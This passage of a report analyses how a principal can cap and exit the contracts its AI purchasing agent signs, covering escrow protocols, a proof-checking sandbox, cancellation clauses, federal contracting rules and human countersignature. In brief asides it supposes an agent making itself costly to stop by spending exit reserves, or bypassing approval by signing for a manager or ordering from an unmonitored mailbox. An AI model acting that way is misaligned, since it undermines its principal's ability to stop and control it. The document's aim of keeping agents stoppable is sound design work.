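Hotels and online shops often use a simpler arrangement, the card authorisation hold. The card issuer sets an amount aside in the customer's account or credit line, and the merchant later captures it (takes the money) or voids the hold. PayPal's holds are valid for 29 days (*Authorize a payment and capture funds later*). American Express requires merchants to void a hold they do not intend to capture (*Transaction Types*). If a merchant captures only part of a Visa or Mastercard hold, the payment company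 Checkout.com automatically releases the rest when the hold expires (*Void a payment*).

No independent party reviews a card hold. The merchant decides whether to capture the money, and the customer must wait for the merchant to void the hold or for it to expire. Disabling an agent's card prevents new holds, but a merchant may still be able to capture an existing one.

When a hold expires, the principal needs no refund, because the money never left the account. But the debt can outlast the hold. A hotel that forgets to capture a payment within 29 days can still bill the guest.

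### When the deposit is all the supplier can claim

Escrow does not by itself limit what the principal owes. If the purchasing agent places a $100 deposit on a $1,200 contract and the principal then stops paying, the supplier can keep the deposit and sue for the rest of its loss. To prevent this, the contract has to make the deposit the only thing the supplier can claim from the principal.

Some legal systems do not let a party exclude liability for deliberate breach in advance, and a principal that stops paying after a shutdown is acting deliberately. A right to end the contract at any time by giving up the deposit is therefore safer than a clause excluding further liability. Using that right is not a breach, so the other party has no grounds to sue for one.

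A supplier might accept this if it can stop the service as soon as payments stop. A deposit of one month's price would then cover a month of unpaid service. A supplier that had to buy equipment for the customer would want a larger deposit or a higher price.

The purchasing agent ties up $36,000 by placing a $100 deposit on each of its 360 live contracts. If the principal cuts the agent off and abandons every contract, the suppliers keep the $36,000 and can claim nothing more. Without the sole-recourse clause, they could also claim up to about $180,000, the rest of the $216,000 outstanding.

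The deposits can also work as a stock limit. Suppose the principal gives the agent a pool of $36,000 for deposits, and separate software blocks any contract that doesn't have both a deposit and the clause. Each deposit stays locked until its contract ends, so the agent cannot have more than 360 contracts at once, however fast it signs or slowly the revocation arrives. A prefunded wallet that only pays instalments does not cap the number of contracts in this way. But if the agent can sign contracts without the clause, the principal has to count any late ones at their full $1,200.

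If the principal could otherwise earn 8 percent a year on the $36,000 locked up in deposits, the deposits cost it $2,880 a year, or about $8 a contract. Holding the full unpaid price of every contract in escrow would tie up $216,000 on average and cost about $48 a contract. This would protect suppliers more, but it would not make leaving any cheaper for the principal.

### A travel contract that requires proofs

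Escrow usually secures one payment, but an agent may make many other commitments while doing the job. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) combines escrow with a limit on those commitments. Its example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa.

The contract lets the agency's agent commit the family to at most €2,000, including fees. The agent may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agency's €300 fee is held separately in escrow. The agency receives it once all three nights are booked and the visa is granted, and the family cannot veto the payment. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass after signing, the family gets the €300 back.

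The agency's agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which holds the escrow and the passport and carries out every action. For each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action cannot break the contract. The Airlock works out what needs proving, and a small program checks the proof. If the check fails, the Airlock does not carry out the action, and the agent receives an error message.

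Let *v* be what the agent can see, and *C(s)* mean that the contract's clauses hold in state *s*. Let *D(i, s, s′)* mean that action *i*, started in state *s*, could lead to state *s′*, according to a model of the tool the agent is using. The agent has to prove:

**For every s with View(s) = v and C(s), and every s′ with D(i, s, s′): C(s′)**

In words, the clauses must still hold after anything the action might lead to, and at every moment while it runs, whatever the agent cannot see. The proof must also show that the model covers the action at all. (A fuller version allows for changes while the Airlock checks the proof.)

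For example, the agent books one night at the Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for €900. It could then prove that another €1,000 booking keeps the total within €2,000, since €1,900 is the most the family could have committed to. No valid proof exists for a €1,200 booking. The agent also tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating yet. When the agent asks for a rating, it gets a 5, and asking again returns the same recorded rating.

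The Airlock automatically refunds the €300 at the deadline, even if no agent is still running. But the hotel bookings remain after the contract ends, and payment instructions the Airlock has already sent can still produce charges. The contract limits these late charges but does not cancel them, so if the visa never arrives, the family could get its €300 back and still owe hotels up to €2,000.

The family also has no right to end the contract early. If its own assistant hired the agency and the family switched that assistant off on day 3, the agency's agent could keep making bookings for another 27 days, within the €2,000. The framework allows other grounds for termination, so the family could have asked for a right to end the contract when it revokes its assistant's authority.

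Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold throughout, and that payment or termination begins by the deadline. They do not guarantee that a bank completes the refund. The proof rests on seven assumptions, none of which requires the agent to be honest:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The tool models cover everything an action can lead to.
- The steps that the Airlock takes by itself, such as starting the contract, also keep to the clauses.
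- The Airlock runs as designed.
- Its records match what has happened in the world.
- The clauses express what the parties wanted.
- The agent has no way to act except through the Airlock.

The assumption about records is probably the hardest to secure for a principal's debts, because it depends on outside companies. If a payment provider let a hotel charge €1,300 on a booking recorded at €900, the family could exceed its budget even though every proof was valid. The clauses can also be wrong. A contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates would allow a useless trip.

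Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that before signing, the parties record who is responsible for each assumption. The researchers have checked their proofs by computer, but have not yet measured how often agents can find the proofs they need in time, or at what cost.

### Who can get the money back?

Coinbase and Shopify built their Commerce Payments Protocol to bring something like card holds to digital currency. Shopify merchants can use it to accept USDC, a currency pegged to the dollar. The money sits in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain called Base. According to Base, nobody can change this program or turn it off.

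The protocol has six operations, and a company called the operator controls five of them. The operator can authorise a payment, which moves the buyer's money into escrow, and then capture that money for the merchant. It can also charge the buyer in a single step, void a payment before capture, or refund it afterwards. The buyer controls only the sixth operation, reclaim, which returns uncaptured money after the authorisation expires.

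The operator can capture a payment in parts, for instance as a merchant ships an order. In an example from Base's *Capture an Authorization*, the merchant receives 64 of 100 USDC, and the buyer can reclaim the other 36 once the deadline passes. The buyer signs the merchant's address, the maximum amount and the deadlines in advance, and the operator cannot alter them. But the program does not check whether the merchant has shipped anything, so the buyer depends on the operator not to capture too early.

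Reclaiming the money requires access to the buyer's wallet. If the agent held the only key and the principal deleted that key, nobody could reclaim the payment. The operator could still void it, but the money would return to a wallet that nobody could open. The principal should therefore own the wallet and give the agent a separate key that the principal can remove.

Deleting the key also leaves earlier signatures valid. If the agent has signed a payment that the operator has not yet collected, the operator can still move the money into escrow until the approval expires. To prevent this, the principal would have to empty the wallet first.

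ERC-8183 is a proposed standard for hiring agents through escrow on Ethereum, another blockchain. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026) set out its rules in a draft, *ERC-8183*. AgentLux has published a version that it uses for its own services.

A job under ERC-8183 has a client, a provider and an evaluator. The client can cancel freely until it puts the money in escrow. After that, only the evaluator can reject the job or, once the provider has submitted its work, approve it. If the evaluator has done neither by the expiry date, anyone can trigger a refund to the client's wallet.

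This makes recovery somewhat easier than under the Commerce Payments Protocol, because the principal can start the refund without the agent's key, though the principal still needs a key to spend the money once it arrives. If the agent was also the evaluator, which the draft permits, revoking its key leaves nobody able to reject the job early.

The draft's sample code requires a job's expiry date to be more than five minutes ahead but sets no maximum, so a malfunctioning agent could lock up money for ten years. A principal should have separate software reject any job with a distant expiry date.

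A third design, from Coinbase, handles many small payments to the same seller. The buyer deposits money once and signs a voucher for the running total as it uses the service, and the seller cashes the vouchers later. The buyer can withdraw the remaining money after a delay of at least 15 minutes.

Cantina's security review, *Coinbase*, found that these vouchers never expire and that the buyer cannot cancel them. In its example, a buyer signs a voucher for up to $200 and the seller claims $50. The buyer withdraws the remaining deposit and later deposits another $100 for a different purpose. The seller can use the old voucher to take that $100. After revoking an agent, a principal should therefore withdraw the balance and never reuse the same account with that seller.

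Cantina also found that money could become stuck permanently. The company behind USDC can block a wallet from receiving payments, and Coinbase's program has no way to send the money elsewhere. If the buyer's wallet were blocked during a withdrawal, even a principal with the right key could not recover the deposit.

| Design | Who can return the money early | What happens at the deadline | What the principal needs if the agent's key is gone |
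|---|---|---|---|
| Card hold | Merchant | The hold lapses | Nothing |
| Commerce Payments Protocol | Operator | The buyer can reclaim uncaptured money | Its own key to the buyer's wallet |
| ERC-8183 | Evaluator | Anyone can trigger a refund | Its own key to the client's wallet |
| Coinbase vouchers | Seller, or the buyer after a delay | There is no deadline | Its own key to the buyer's wallet |
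| Travel contract | Nobody, unless the visa is refused | The Airlock refunds the fee | Control of the account that receives the refund |

None of these designs makes the deposit the seller's only recourse. Crapis and colleagues call a rejection final and provide no way to appeal, but the rejection is final only for the money in the program. A seller who thinks the evaluator was wrong could still sue the principal for the price, unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

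### Who decides whether the work was done?

Escrow is only as fair as the person or program that decides when to release the money. Under ERC-8183, a dishonest evaluator can approve worthless work or reject good work. The sample code also lets the evaluator earn a percentage of the price, but only for work it approves, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Whoever administers the escrow program can also replace its code while it holds other people's money.

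Escrow does not protect the provider from a slow evaluator. If the provider submits good work on time but the evaluator does not respond before the expiry date, the client can take back the whole payment and may keep the work. In the online discussion of *ERC-8183*, someone who runs an evaluation service noted that jobs get stuck when an evaluator goes offline, and that clients will want more than an eventual refund. A later expiry date would protect the provider better but lock up the client's money for longer.

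The client can instead act as its own evaluator, which suits a principal that wants to stop cheaply. The principal could get all its deposits back by rejecting every unfinished job on the day it shuts the agent down. But the client could also reject finished work, so providers would have little protection, and good ones might refuse the job or ask for payment in advance.

The travel contract avoids some of these arguments because software can verify that a hotel has confirmed a booking. For judgements such as whether a hotel is good enough, the family and the agency agree in advance on an AI model and a prompt, and treat the model's first rating as final so that the agency can't keep asking until it gets a better one. A hotel could still write its description to get a higher rating.

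### When the agent handles more than its fee

Escrow protects much less when a client has to hand over money before anyone can check the result. Suppose a principal's agent hires a trading agent for a $50 fee to convert $10,000 into another currency. In ERC-8183's example of such a job, the fee goes into escrow, but the money to be converted goes straight to the trading agent. If the trading agent never delivers, the principal gets the $50 back when the job expires, but the example has no step that returns the $10,000.

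*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the Agentic Risk Standard, a proposal that researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two companies published in April 2026. They consider escrow enough for jobs such as writing a report, where little more than the fee is at stake. For jobs that involve the client's capital, they would require the provider to post collateral before it can handle the money. An underwriter could also charge a premium and promise to reimburse the client if the agent fails.

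In the currency example, collateral of $10,000 would cover the whole loss, but the provider would have to tie up as much money as it handles. An underwriter can work with less money because most jobs succeed, if it can estimate how often agents fail. The researchers expect pricing that risk accurately to be the main bottleneck.

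## Can expiry and cancellation clauses make commitments cheap to leave?

A principal can leave most of its agent's contracts cheaply if each contract gives it a right to leave. An expiry date on the agent's own authority, as in AP2's one-hour mandates, does not shorten the contracts the agent has already signed, so a credential that lasts one hour can still leave the principal with a three-year contract.

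Offers need their own expiry date. Suppose the agent has offered to buy a $1,200 service from each of 20 suppliers and left the offers open for 30 days. All 20 could accept three weeks after the agent is shut down, which would cost the principal $24,000. The principal can often withdraw an offer before it is accepted, but only if it knows about the offer and reaches the supplier in time. An offer that expires after 24 hours lapses without the principal having to do anything.

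### Terms that end a contract early

A maximum contract term is the easiest of these clauses for software to check. For the purchasing agent, a three-month maximum means owing $54,000 instead of $216,000, and the contracts end without anyone having to cancel them.

Automatic renewal undoes this benefit. Suppose each 12-month contract renews for another year unless somebody cancels it, and the agent has been sending the cancellations. Once the agent is off, one contract renews every day and adds $1,200 to the debt. The principal should let the agent sign only contracts that lapse unless somebody renews them.

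Termination for convenience is a right to end a contract even if the other side has done nothing wrong. It usually comes with a notice period, a fee or both. With 30 days' notice, 330 of the purchasing agent's 360 contracts cost $100 each to leave. The other 30 have less than a month left and cost $50 each on average. The total is $34,500, or 16 percent of the original $216,000.

That figure assumes that somebody sends the notices on the day of the shutdown. The contracts cost $1,200 a day between them, so a two-week delay would add about $15,000. (It would add slightly more if some contracts did not run out in the meantime.)

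A cancellation fee lets the principal leave a contract at once for a fixed sum. If the fee is the price of two months, the principal pays $200 on each of the 300 contracts with more than two months left and lets the other 60 run out.

| Term in every contract | Owed at the cut-off | What somebody has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months, no exit right | $216,000 | Nothing |
| Fee of two months' price | $66,000 | Cancel 300 contracts |
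| Maximum term of three months, no renewal | $54,000 | Nothing |
| 30 days' notice | $34,500 | Cancel 330 contracts |
| Maximum term of one month, no renewal | $18,000 | Nothing |

One-month contracts leave about half as much owed as longer contracts with a month's notice, because on average a one-month contract is already half over when the agent stops. But the agent has to sign 12 of them a day to buy the same services, and a supplier can raise its price or drop the customer every month.

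A right to transfer the contract helps when the principal no longer needs a service but someone else does. If a contract has six months left at $100 a month and another company will pay only $70, the principal can transfer it and pay the difference, which is $180 instead of $600. The clause should release the principal completely, or the supplier may demand payment from it when the new customer stops paying. A transfer right does not reduce the most the principal could owe, because there may be nobody willing to take over the contract.

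### How the US government limits the cost of leaving

US federal agencies have a problem like that of the agent's principal. Congress provides much of their money a year at a time, but they buy things that take several years to build. If Congress withholds the next year's money, the agency has to stop. *Subpart 17.1* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook, addresses this problem in contracts that cover up to five years of purchases.

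Each of these contracts has a cancellation ceiling, the most the contractor can receive if the government cancels the remaining years. The ceiling covers start-up costs, such as special tools and staff training, that the contractor expected to recover over the whole contract. It normally excludes labour and materials for the cancelled years, because the contractor has not yet needed them.

In the FAR's worked example, start-up costs are 10 percent of the total price, and the five years account for 30, 30, 20, 10 and 10 percent of the work. The table applies these percentages to a $10 million contract.

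| First year cancelled | Price of the cancelled years | Cancellation ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Second | $7 million | $700,000 |
| Third | $4 million | $400,000 |
| Fourth | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Fifth | $1 million | $100,000 |

The ceiling is always 10 percent of the price of the cancelled work. If the purchasing agent's suppliers had similar start-up costs and let the principal cancel on these terms at any time, leaving all 360 contracts would cost at most $21,600.

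Federal cancellation is less flexible than that. It happens only between fiscal years and cancels all the remaining years of the contract at once. The government can also terminate a contract for convenience at any time, in whole or in part. If it terminates a whole multi-year contract this way, it owes no more than the money already available for the work plus the cancellation ceiling.

Under the *FAR Overhaul*, a model text for the government's rewrite of its purchasing rules, the agency must also commit enough money at signing to cover either the full contract or the first year plus any potential cancellation and termination costs. For the $10 million contract, that means at least $3.7 million. Nearly all federal agencies have adopted the model texts, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

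Most agencies must notify Congress and wait before they sign a multi-year contract with a cancellation ceiling above $20 million. The threshold is $200 million for the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard. These thresholds are based on the cost of leaving the contract, not its price, and a principal could use the same test to decide which of its agent's contracts to review more closely.

The rules proposed in September 2026 would remove a general five-year cap on contract length and rely on the limits in existing statutes, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026).

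### A cap for contracts without a fixed price

Some federal contracts have no fixed price. The government repays the contractor's costs, which may be hard to predict, and provides the money in stages. A standard clause, *52.232-22 Limitation of Funds* (1984), limits what the government can owe at each stage to the amount it has allotted so far.

The contractor has to warn the government when it expects its total costs to pass 75 percent of the allotment within the next 60 days. If the government does not add money, the contractor can stop work. The government owes nothing for costs above the allotment, "whether incurred during the course of the contract or as a result of termination".

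Suppose the allotment is $1 million. A contractor that has spent $600,000 and expects to spend another $200,000 in the next 60 days has to give notice, because the $800,000 total is more than 75 percent of the allotment. If it carries on until it has spent $950,000 and the government then ends the contract, closing down might cost another $150,000. The government would pay $50,000 of that and the contractor would lose the other $100,000. To avoid this loss, the contractor has to stop while enough of the allotment is left to cover its closing costs.

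An agent's metered contracts often have no maximum price, and a similar clause would give them one. A contract with a $500 allotment would count as $500 under a stock limit, and the supplier would have to ask before exceeding that amount.

Only the contracting officer, who is responsible for the contract, can raise the allotment, and only in writing. A principal could copy this rule by naming a person who must approve any increase.

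### Who would pay to end Constellation?

NASA's Constellation programme, which was meant to return astronauts to the Moon, shows how such a cap can fail. On February 1, 2010, the president proposed cancelling the programme. Its six main contracts, with five companies, all contained the Limitation of Funds clause, but most of the companies had set aside no money for closing down.

Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), investigated the dispute that followed. In GAO's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration—Constellation Program and Appropriations Restrictions, Part II* (2010), four of the five contractors explain that they had spent their full allotments on the work because NASA had previously paid termination costs even when these exceeded the allotment. In August 2009, NASA reminded one of them, ATK, of the clause. ATK replied that it would continue to rely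 on NASA's "long standing course of conduct".

By June 2010, the contractors' estimates of potential termination costs had reached $994 million. NASA told Congress that, after allowing for these costs, it was $991 million short for the rest of the year's planned work, and it slowed the work down. Three of the contractors cut staff on the programme or planned to, and two of them at least partly blamed the change in how NASA treated termination costs.

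GAO found that NASA was following the clause in 2010, but took no position on whether NASA had ever promised to pay more than the clause required. A principal that regularly pays above its cap gives suppliers a reason to ignore the cap, and perhaps a legal argument that the cap no longer applies.

In a clearer arrangement, NASA and Boeing added clauses to two contracts in January 2010, letting Boeing claim certain termination costs of up to $29 million on one and $52 million on the other. NASA immediately recorded both amounts as obligations, so it had to have the money available before anyone decided to end the contracts.

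NASA's chief financial officer told Congress that contractors had "erroneously assumed" they did not need to set money aside, but admitted that NASA had not managed them properly. The Orlando Sentinel (2010) reported that unnamed officials had privately accused a former NASA administrator of ignoring termination costs to put as much money as possible into the programme and make it harder to cancel. Whether or not they were right, an agent that can spend the money reserved for leaving its contracts can make itself more expensive to stop, so the principal should keep that money where the agent cannot reach it.

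Other NASA programmes had similar gaps. GAO's *NASA Needs to Better Assess Contract Termination Liability Risks and Ensure Consistency* (2011) examined 14 contracts on 13 other projects. NASA's purchasing staff generally did not track what it would cost to end a contract, and contractors kept working even when their allotments clearly did not cover it. One contractor asked for more money after spending over 99 percent of its allotment.

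In fiscal year 2010, NASA terminated 28 of its 16,343 contracts and orders, few enough for everyone to overlook the risk. Relying on a contractor to keep money for closing costs works badly when the chance of a shutdown rises suddenly, because the contractor may have spent the money by then. A principal is likely to shut down its AI agent just as suddenly.

A different NASA clause, available on FindLaw, makes the cost of termination harder to overlook. It requires notice when the total that would be owed, including subcontracts and settlement costs, approaches 75 percent of the allotment.

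Even with a cap, it can take a long time to learn the exact amount owed. GAO notes that contractors have a year to submit their claims after a termination for convenience. The government proposed shorter deadlines in June 2026, according to the title of Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Proposes Shorter Deadlines for Contractors to Submit Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026). A principal facing a similar wait would have to keep the full capped amount in reserve until the claim is settled.

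### Fourteen days to withdraw

Consumers have some exit rights without negotiating for them. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive (EUR-Lex, 2022) lets them withdraw from most contracts made at a distance, including online purchases, within 14 days and without giving a reason. For services, the period starts when the parties enter into the contract. For goods, it starts on delivery, or on delivery of the last item if an order arrives in parts. If the trader fails to tell the consumer about the right, the period can last up to 12 months longer.

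Withdrawal ends both sides' obligations, and the trader has to refund the consumer within 14 days. The trader can delay a refund for goods until it receives them or the consumer proves they were sent back. The consumer usually pays for the return.

A consumer who asks for a service to start immediately and then withdraws has to pay for the part already provided. If an agent signs up for a 12-month service costing €1,200 in total and its user withdraws after six days, the user owes about €20. The consumer loses the right to withdraw once the trader has fully performed a paid service that the consumer asked it to start early.

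If the principal in the running example were a consumer, this right would remove only about $16,000 of the $216,000, because 14 of the 360 contracts would be less than two weeks old. But those 14 would include whatever the agent signed shortly before the shutdown. The principal could withdraw from all five contracts signed during the revocation delay, which would otherwise cost $6,000, if it found them in time.

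The exceptions to the right to withdraw include many things that agents buy. They cover certain hotel bookings and bespoke or perishable goods, as Mondaq reports. Consumers also lose the right for digital content, such as a downloadable film, if supply has begun with their express consent and they have acknowledged losing the right (LawPlayer, *Article 16 of Directive 2011/83/EU*). An agent that ticks the consent box to get a file immediately may therefore give up its user's only way to cancel for free.

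Since 19 June 2026, EU rules have also required online traders to provide a withdrawal function, according to K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026). The trader must label it "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, and keep it available throughout the withdrawal period, according to Better Regulation's *Article 11a Exercise of the right of withdrawal from distance contracts* (2023). National laws put the requirement into effect, and Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* reports that Belgium does not yet have one.

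According to the adopted directive, published by the Council of the EU, withdrawing should be as easy as buying. A consumer who has logged in should not have to identify themselves again. The trader should ask for confirmation, to prevent accidental withdrawals, and then send an acknowledgement. The acknowledgement is useful evidence, because the consumer has to prove that they withdrew.

If the agent opened the account and the principal has deleted the login, the principal may be unable to reach the withdrawal button. The principal can still withdraw by any clear statement, such as an email, if it knows which trader to write to.

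These rights belong to consumers, and businesses seldom have anything comparable, so the company behind the purchasing agent would have to negotiate for an exit right in each contract.

### Why cancelling is not the same as reversing

An agent may make several connected commitments before it finishes a task. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes a way to stop a similar sequence, a long database operation, partway through. The operation is divided into smaller steps, each paired with a compensating step. If it fails after step three, the system runs the compensating steps for three, two and one, in that order. The system therefore either completes the whole sequence or compensates for every step it has completed.

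Compensation does not restore the earlier state. Suppose an airline's database shows 50 reservations, an agent makes the 51st, and another customer then makes the 52nd. To cancel the agent's reservation, the system has to subtract one and leave 51, because resetting the number to 50 would erase the other customer's booking. Some steps, such as sending a letter, are harder to take back. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest compensating with a second letter that explains the mistake, but the recipient will still have read the first.

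Undoing a purchasing agent's commitments can also cost money. Suppose an agent books a $400 flight with a $50 cancellation fee, a $900 hotel with free cancellation until Friday, and a non-refundable $200 conference ticket. Cancelling everything before Friday costs $250, which is the flight fee plus the price of the ticket. After Friday it could cost $1,150.

The order of the steps also affects the cost of stopping the agent. If the agent buys the conference ticket last, stopping it before then costs at most $50, as long as the hotel is still free to cancel. If it buys the ticket first, stopping it costs at least $200 from then on. An agent should therefore leave the purchases that are hardest to cancel until the others have succeeded, unless they are likely to sell out.

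The principal needs a way to run compensating steps, such as cancelling a booking, after the agent is off. If the credential that makes bookings is also the only one that can cancel them, disabling it leaves the principal unable to cancel. The principal should keep a separate credential that can cancel but not buy, and store a list of cancellation steps and deadlines outside the agent. If a compensating step fails, for example because a hotel's website is down, a person has to take over.

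### What flexibility costs

A promise the buyer can cancel is worth less to the seller, who may charge more, put less effort into preparing the work, or ask for the same right to cancel. Agents could make this worse by reserving ten hotel rooms and cancelling nine on the last free day. Hotels would probably respond with fees or shorter cancellation periods.

Firm commitments can save money, and federal purchasing rules reflect this. Under *Subpart 17.1*, the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard may sign multi-year contracts for supplies only if these save significantly compared with annual ones, though the rule sets no minimum percentage. Savings can come from avoiding repeated start-up costs and from giving contractors a reason to invest in equipment.

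Amazon Web Services has advertised discounts of up to 72 percent to cloud customers who commit to using a certain amount of computing power for one or three years. At that discount, a service that costs $100 a month on demand would cost $1,008 for three years. The three-year commitment is therefore cheaper for anyone who needs the service for more than about ten months, even if they don't use it for the rest of the term.

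The premium for flexibility can also change over time. Escobari and Jindapon (2014), in *Price Discrimination through Refund Contracts in Airlines*, found that the gap between refundable and non-refundable US airfares narrows as departure approaches and travellers become surer of their plans. An agent that books early therefore tends to pay most for the right to cancel, when its principal is most likely to need it.

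NASA told GAO that managing termination costs does not make a contract more expensive but does require more of the budget up front. One NASA official objected that keeping money continuously available for termination would take millions of dollars away from the work.

Suppose the purchasing agent's suppliers charge 10 percent more for a right to leave on 30 days' notice, so each contract costs $110 a month. The principal pays an extra $43,200 a year across its 360 contracts, but the cost of leaving them all falls from $216,000 to about $38,000, a saving of $178,000. Considering only expected cost, the right is worth buying if the chance of having to abandon all the contracts in a given year is above 24 percent. If suppliers charge only 2 percent more, the threshold is about 5 percent.

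This calculation leaves out how the exit right affects the decision to stop the agent. Suppose the services are useless without the agent, and a malfunctioning agent would cause $400,000 of damage if it kept running. If an operator stops the agent when *p* × *L* exceeds *K*, a principal with firm contracts would wait until it was 54 percent sure that something was wrong, while one with the exit right would stop at just under 10 percent. Some of the damage avoided by stopping earlier counts as a benefit of flexibility, so flexibility can be worth buying even when a shutdown is less likely than the thresholds suggest.

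An exit right is worth little if the principal would keep the service after switching the agent off. The federal conditions for multi-year supply contracts are a sensible test for other cases. The contract has to save money, the agency has to expect stable needs, little change in the product's design and continued funding, and its cost estimates have to be realistic. A company's electricity supply could pass a similar test, but a one-year subscription to data that only the agent reads probably would not.

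## When does a human countersignature keep commitments small?

Some contracts are worth signing even though they are expensive to leave, and a principal may want a person to decide which ones. That person can prevent an obligation only by stepping in before the contract binds the principal. When the contract becomes binding often depends on what the supplier has been told.

Suppose the purchasing agent wants to order a service for $4,800, and the company requires a manager's approval for anything above $1,000. The company's software holds the order until the manager clicks "approve", but the supplier doesn't know about this step. If the agent emails the same order from a mailbox that the software doesn't control, the company may owe $4,800 through apparent authority. Internal approval therefore limits commitments only to the extent that the agent is kept from ordering in other ways.

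Suppose that under the framework agreement with the supplier, no order above $1,000 takes effect until a named manager has signed it. The agent's email is then only a proposal, and a supplier that delivered anyway could hardly claim it believed there was a contract. Requiring this countersignature clearly prevents the obligation from arising.

Swiss law makes a similar distinction for people who hold a registered power to sign for a business. Under Article 460 of *The Code of Obligations* (droit-bilingue.ch, 1911), a business can give this power to two people jointly, so that one signature does not bind it, or confine the power to one branch. Any other limit has no effect on outsiders who act in good faith. A private instruction to spend at most 1,000 francs would therefore not release the business from a 5,000-franc contract, but a missing second signature could.

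German businesses have to enter such a joint power in the commercial register, according to Lexmea's *§ 53 HGB*. An AI agent appears in no such register, so its principal has to tell each supplier directly about the countersignature, and also tell them when the named manager leaves.

### What a countersignature removes from the bill

In the earlier calculation, the five contracts the agent signed during the revocation delay could cost $250,000 if its credential was valid for $50,000 contracts. If every supplier knows that contracts above $1,000 need a manager's signature, the five contracts can cost at most $5,000 in total. If every contract needs a manager's signature, they cost nothing unless the manager signs them.

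This protection works however slowly the revocation spreads. Even if half the company's gateways still accept the agent's credential, the manager only has to stop signing. But the protection fails if the agent can sign for the manager, which may be possible if it operates a computer where the manager is logged in. Unsigned proposals should also lapse after a few days, so that nobody approves one by mistake a month after the shutdown.

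Countersigning each contract does not by itself prevent the $216,000 debt on existing contracts, because a manager who approved one sensible $1,200 contract every day would reach the same total. The approval screen should therefore show the total already owed as well as the new contract, and a stock limit on that total is still necessary.

### The MasterChef contract that one side never signed

A signature requirement can stop applying if the parties behave as though they had a contract. JD Supra describes an English case, *Reveille v Anotech* (2016), about a deal to feature a company's cookware in the American version of MasterChef. The memo was not supposed to be binding until both companies had signed it. Only one did, but the Court of Appeal held that they had a contract.

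The television company, Reveille, had not signed but had carried out its side of the deal. The In-House Lawyer's *Conduct or contract?* reports that the trial judge reasoned that the signature clause protected only Reveille, so Reveille could waive it and had communicated the waiver through its conduct. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision, according to 3PB's *The Reveille v. Anotech Decision*. Herrington Carmichael's *When Conduct Results in a Binding Contract* points out that courts do not reach this conclusion lightly.

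A principal that requires its own countersignature is in Reveille's position. If its staff start using a service before anyone has countersigned, or its accounts department pays the first invoice, the supplier could argue that the principal has waived the requirement. The agent's use of the service might have the same effect. The principal's software should block payment and use until the signature exists, and the framework agreement should say that only the named manager can waive the requirement, and only in writing.

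### A $3,800 invoice and a $50,000 proposal

Most companies already use approval thresholds, under which small purchases go through and larger ones need a person's approval. Dual approval requires two people to approve purchases above a higher threshold. Step-up approval adds a check when a request falls outside the agent's standing limits.

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) combine all three in *Provable Authority*, which describes their design for checking authority before a payment. They work for ChainIT, which sells identity and payment software. In the paper's example, a finance director named Jane may approve payments of up to $100,000, but those above $25,000 need a second approver. She lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month.

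The agent receives a $3,800 invoice from an established supplier. The invoice is within the agent's limits, so without involving a human, the software reserves $3,800 and issues a credential that works once, for that payment only.

Then the agent proposes paying a new supplier $50,000. It may prepare this payment but not make it, so the proposal goes to Jane and a second approver. Both approve a digital fingerprint of the payment, calculated from details such as the payee, destination account, amount and currency. If any of these details changes, the fingerprint no longer matches and the approvals are void. The software checks the supplier and the company's rules again before it releases the money.

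Approving the $50,000 payment does not raise the agent's $5,000 and $25,000 limits, which still apply to its next proposal. This is a better rule than the "always allow" button in many agent products, which turns one approval into a standing permission.

The design is weak at limiting debts because it checks payments, and the company usually owes the money by the time an invoice arrives. The fingerprint's suggested minimum contents also omit the contract's length. If the $3,800 invoice were the first of twelve monthly ones, it would pass as $3,800, although the contract committed the company to $45,600. To limit the debt, Jane has to approve the service when the agent orders it.

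Blackburn and colleagues also acknowledge that the design cannot stop an authorised person from being deceived about an invoice, or two approvers from colluding.

### What should send a contract to a human?

A threshold on the first payment misses most of what the purchasing agent signs, since each $1,200 contract starts with a payment of $100. The table shows which orders would reach a human under four rules. The first three apply to amounts above $1,000, and the fourth applies to contracts longer than 12 months.

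| Order | First payment | Total value | Exit cost | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months at $100, no exit right | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 12 months at $100, 30 days' notice | No | Yes | No | No |
| 36 months at $25, no exit right | No | No | No | Yes |
| $1,500 hotel, paid on booking, free to cancel until Friday | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Two six-month contracts at $100 a month, no exit right | No | No | No | No |

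Total value is the safest single trigger for a countersignature. If the trigger is exit cost instead, the manager reviews fewer harmless orders, but somebody has to cancel in time, for example before the hotel's Friday deadline. With a limit on the term, the manager also reviews cheap contracts that would bind the principal for years. Any commitment without a maximum price or an end date should go to a human, regardless of its first payment.

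None of the four rules catches the two $600 contracts, which together cost as much as the single $1,200 contract. The software could add up all new contracts with the same supplier over the past 30 days, but the agent might use two suppliers. A stricter rule is to add up everything the agent has signed since the last human approval. The first $600 contract passes, and the second needs a signature because it would bring the total to $1,200. The agent then can't add more than $1,000 of commitments between approvals, however it divides them.

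As with a stock limit, the principal's own software has to apply this rule and confirm each order to the supplier.

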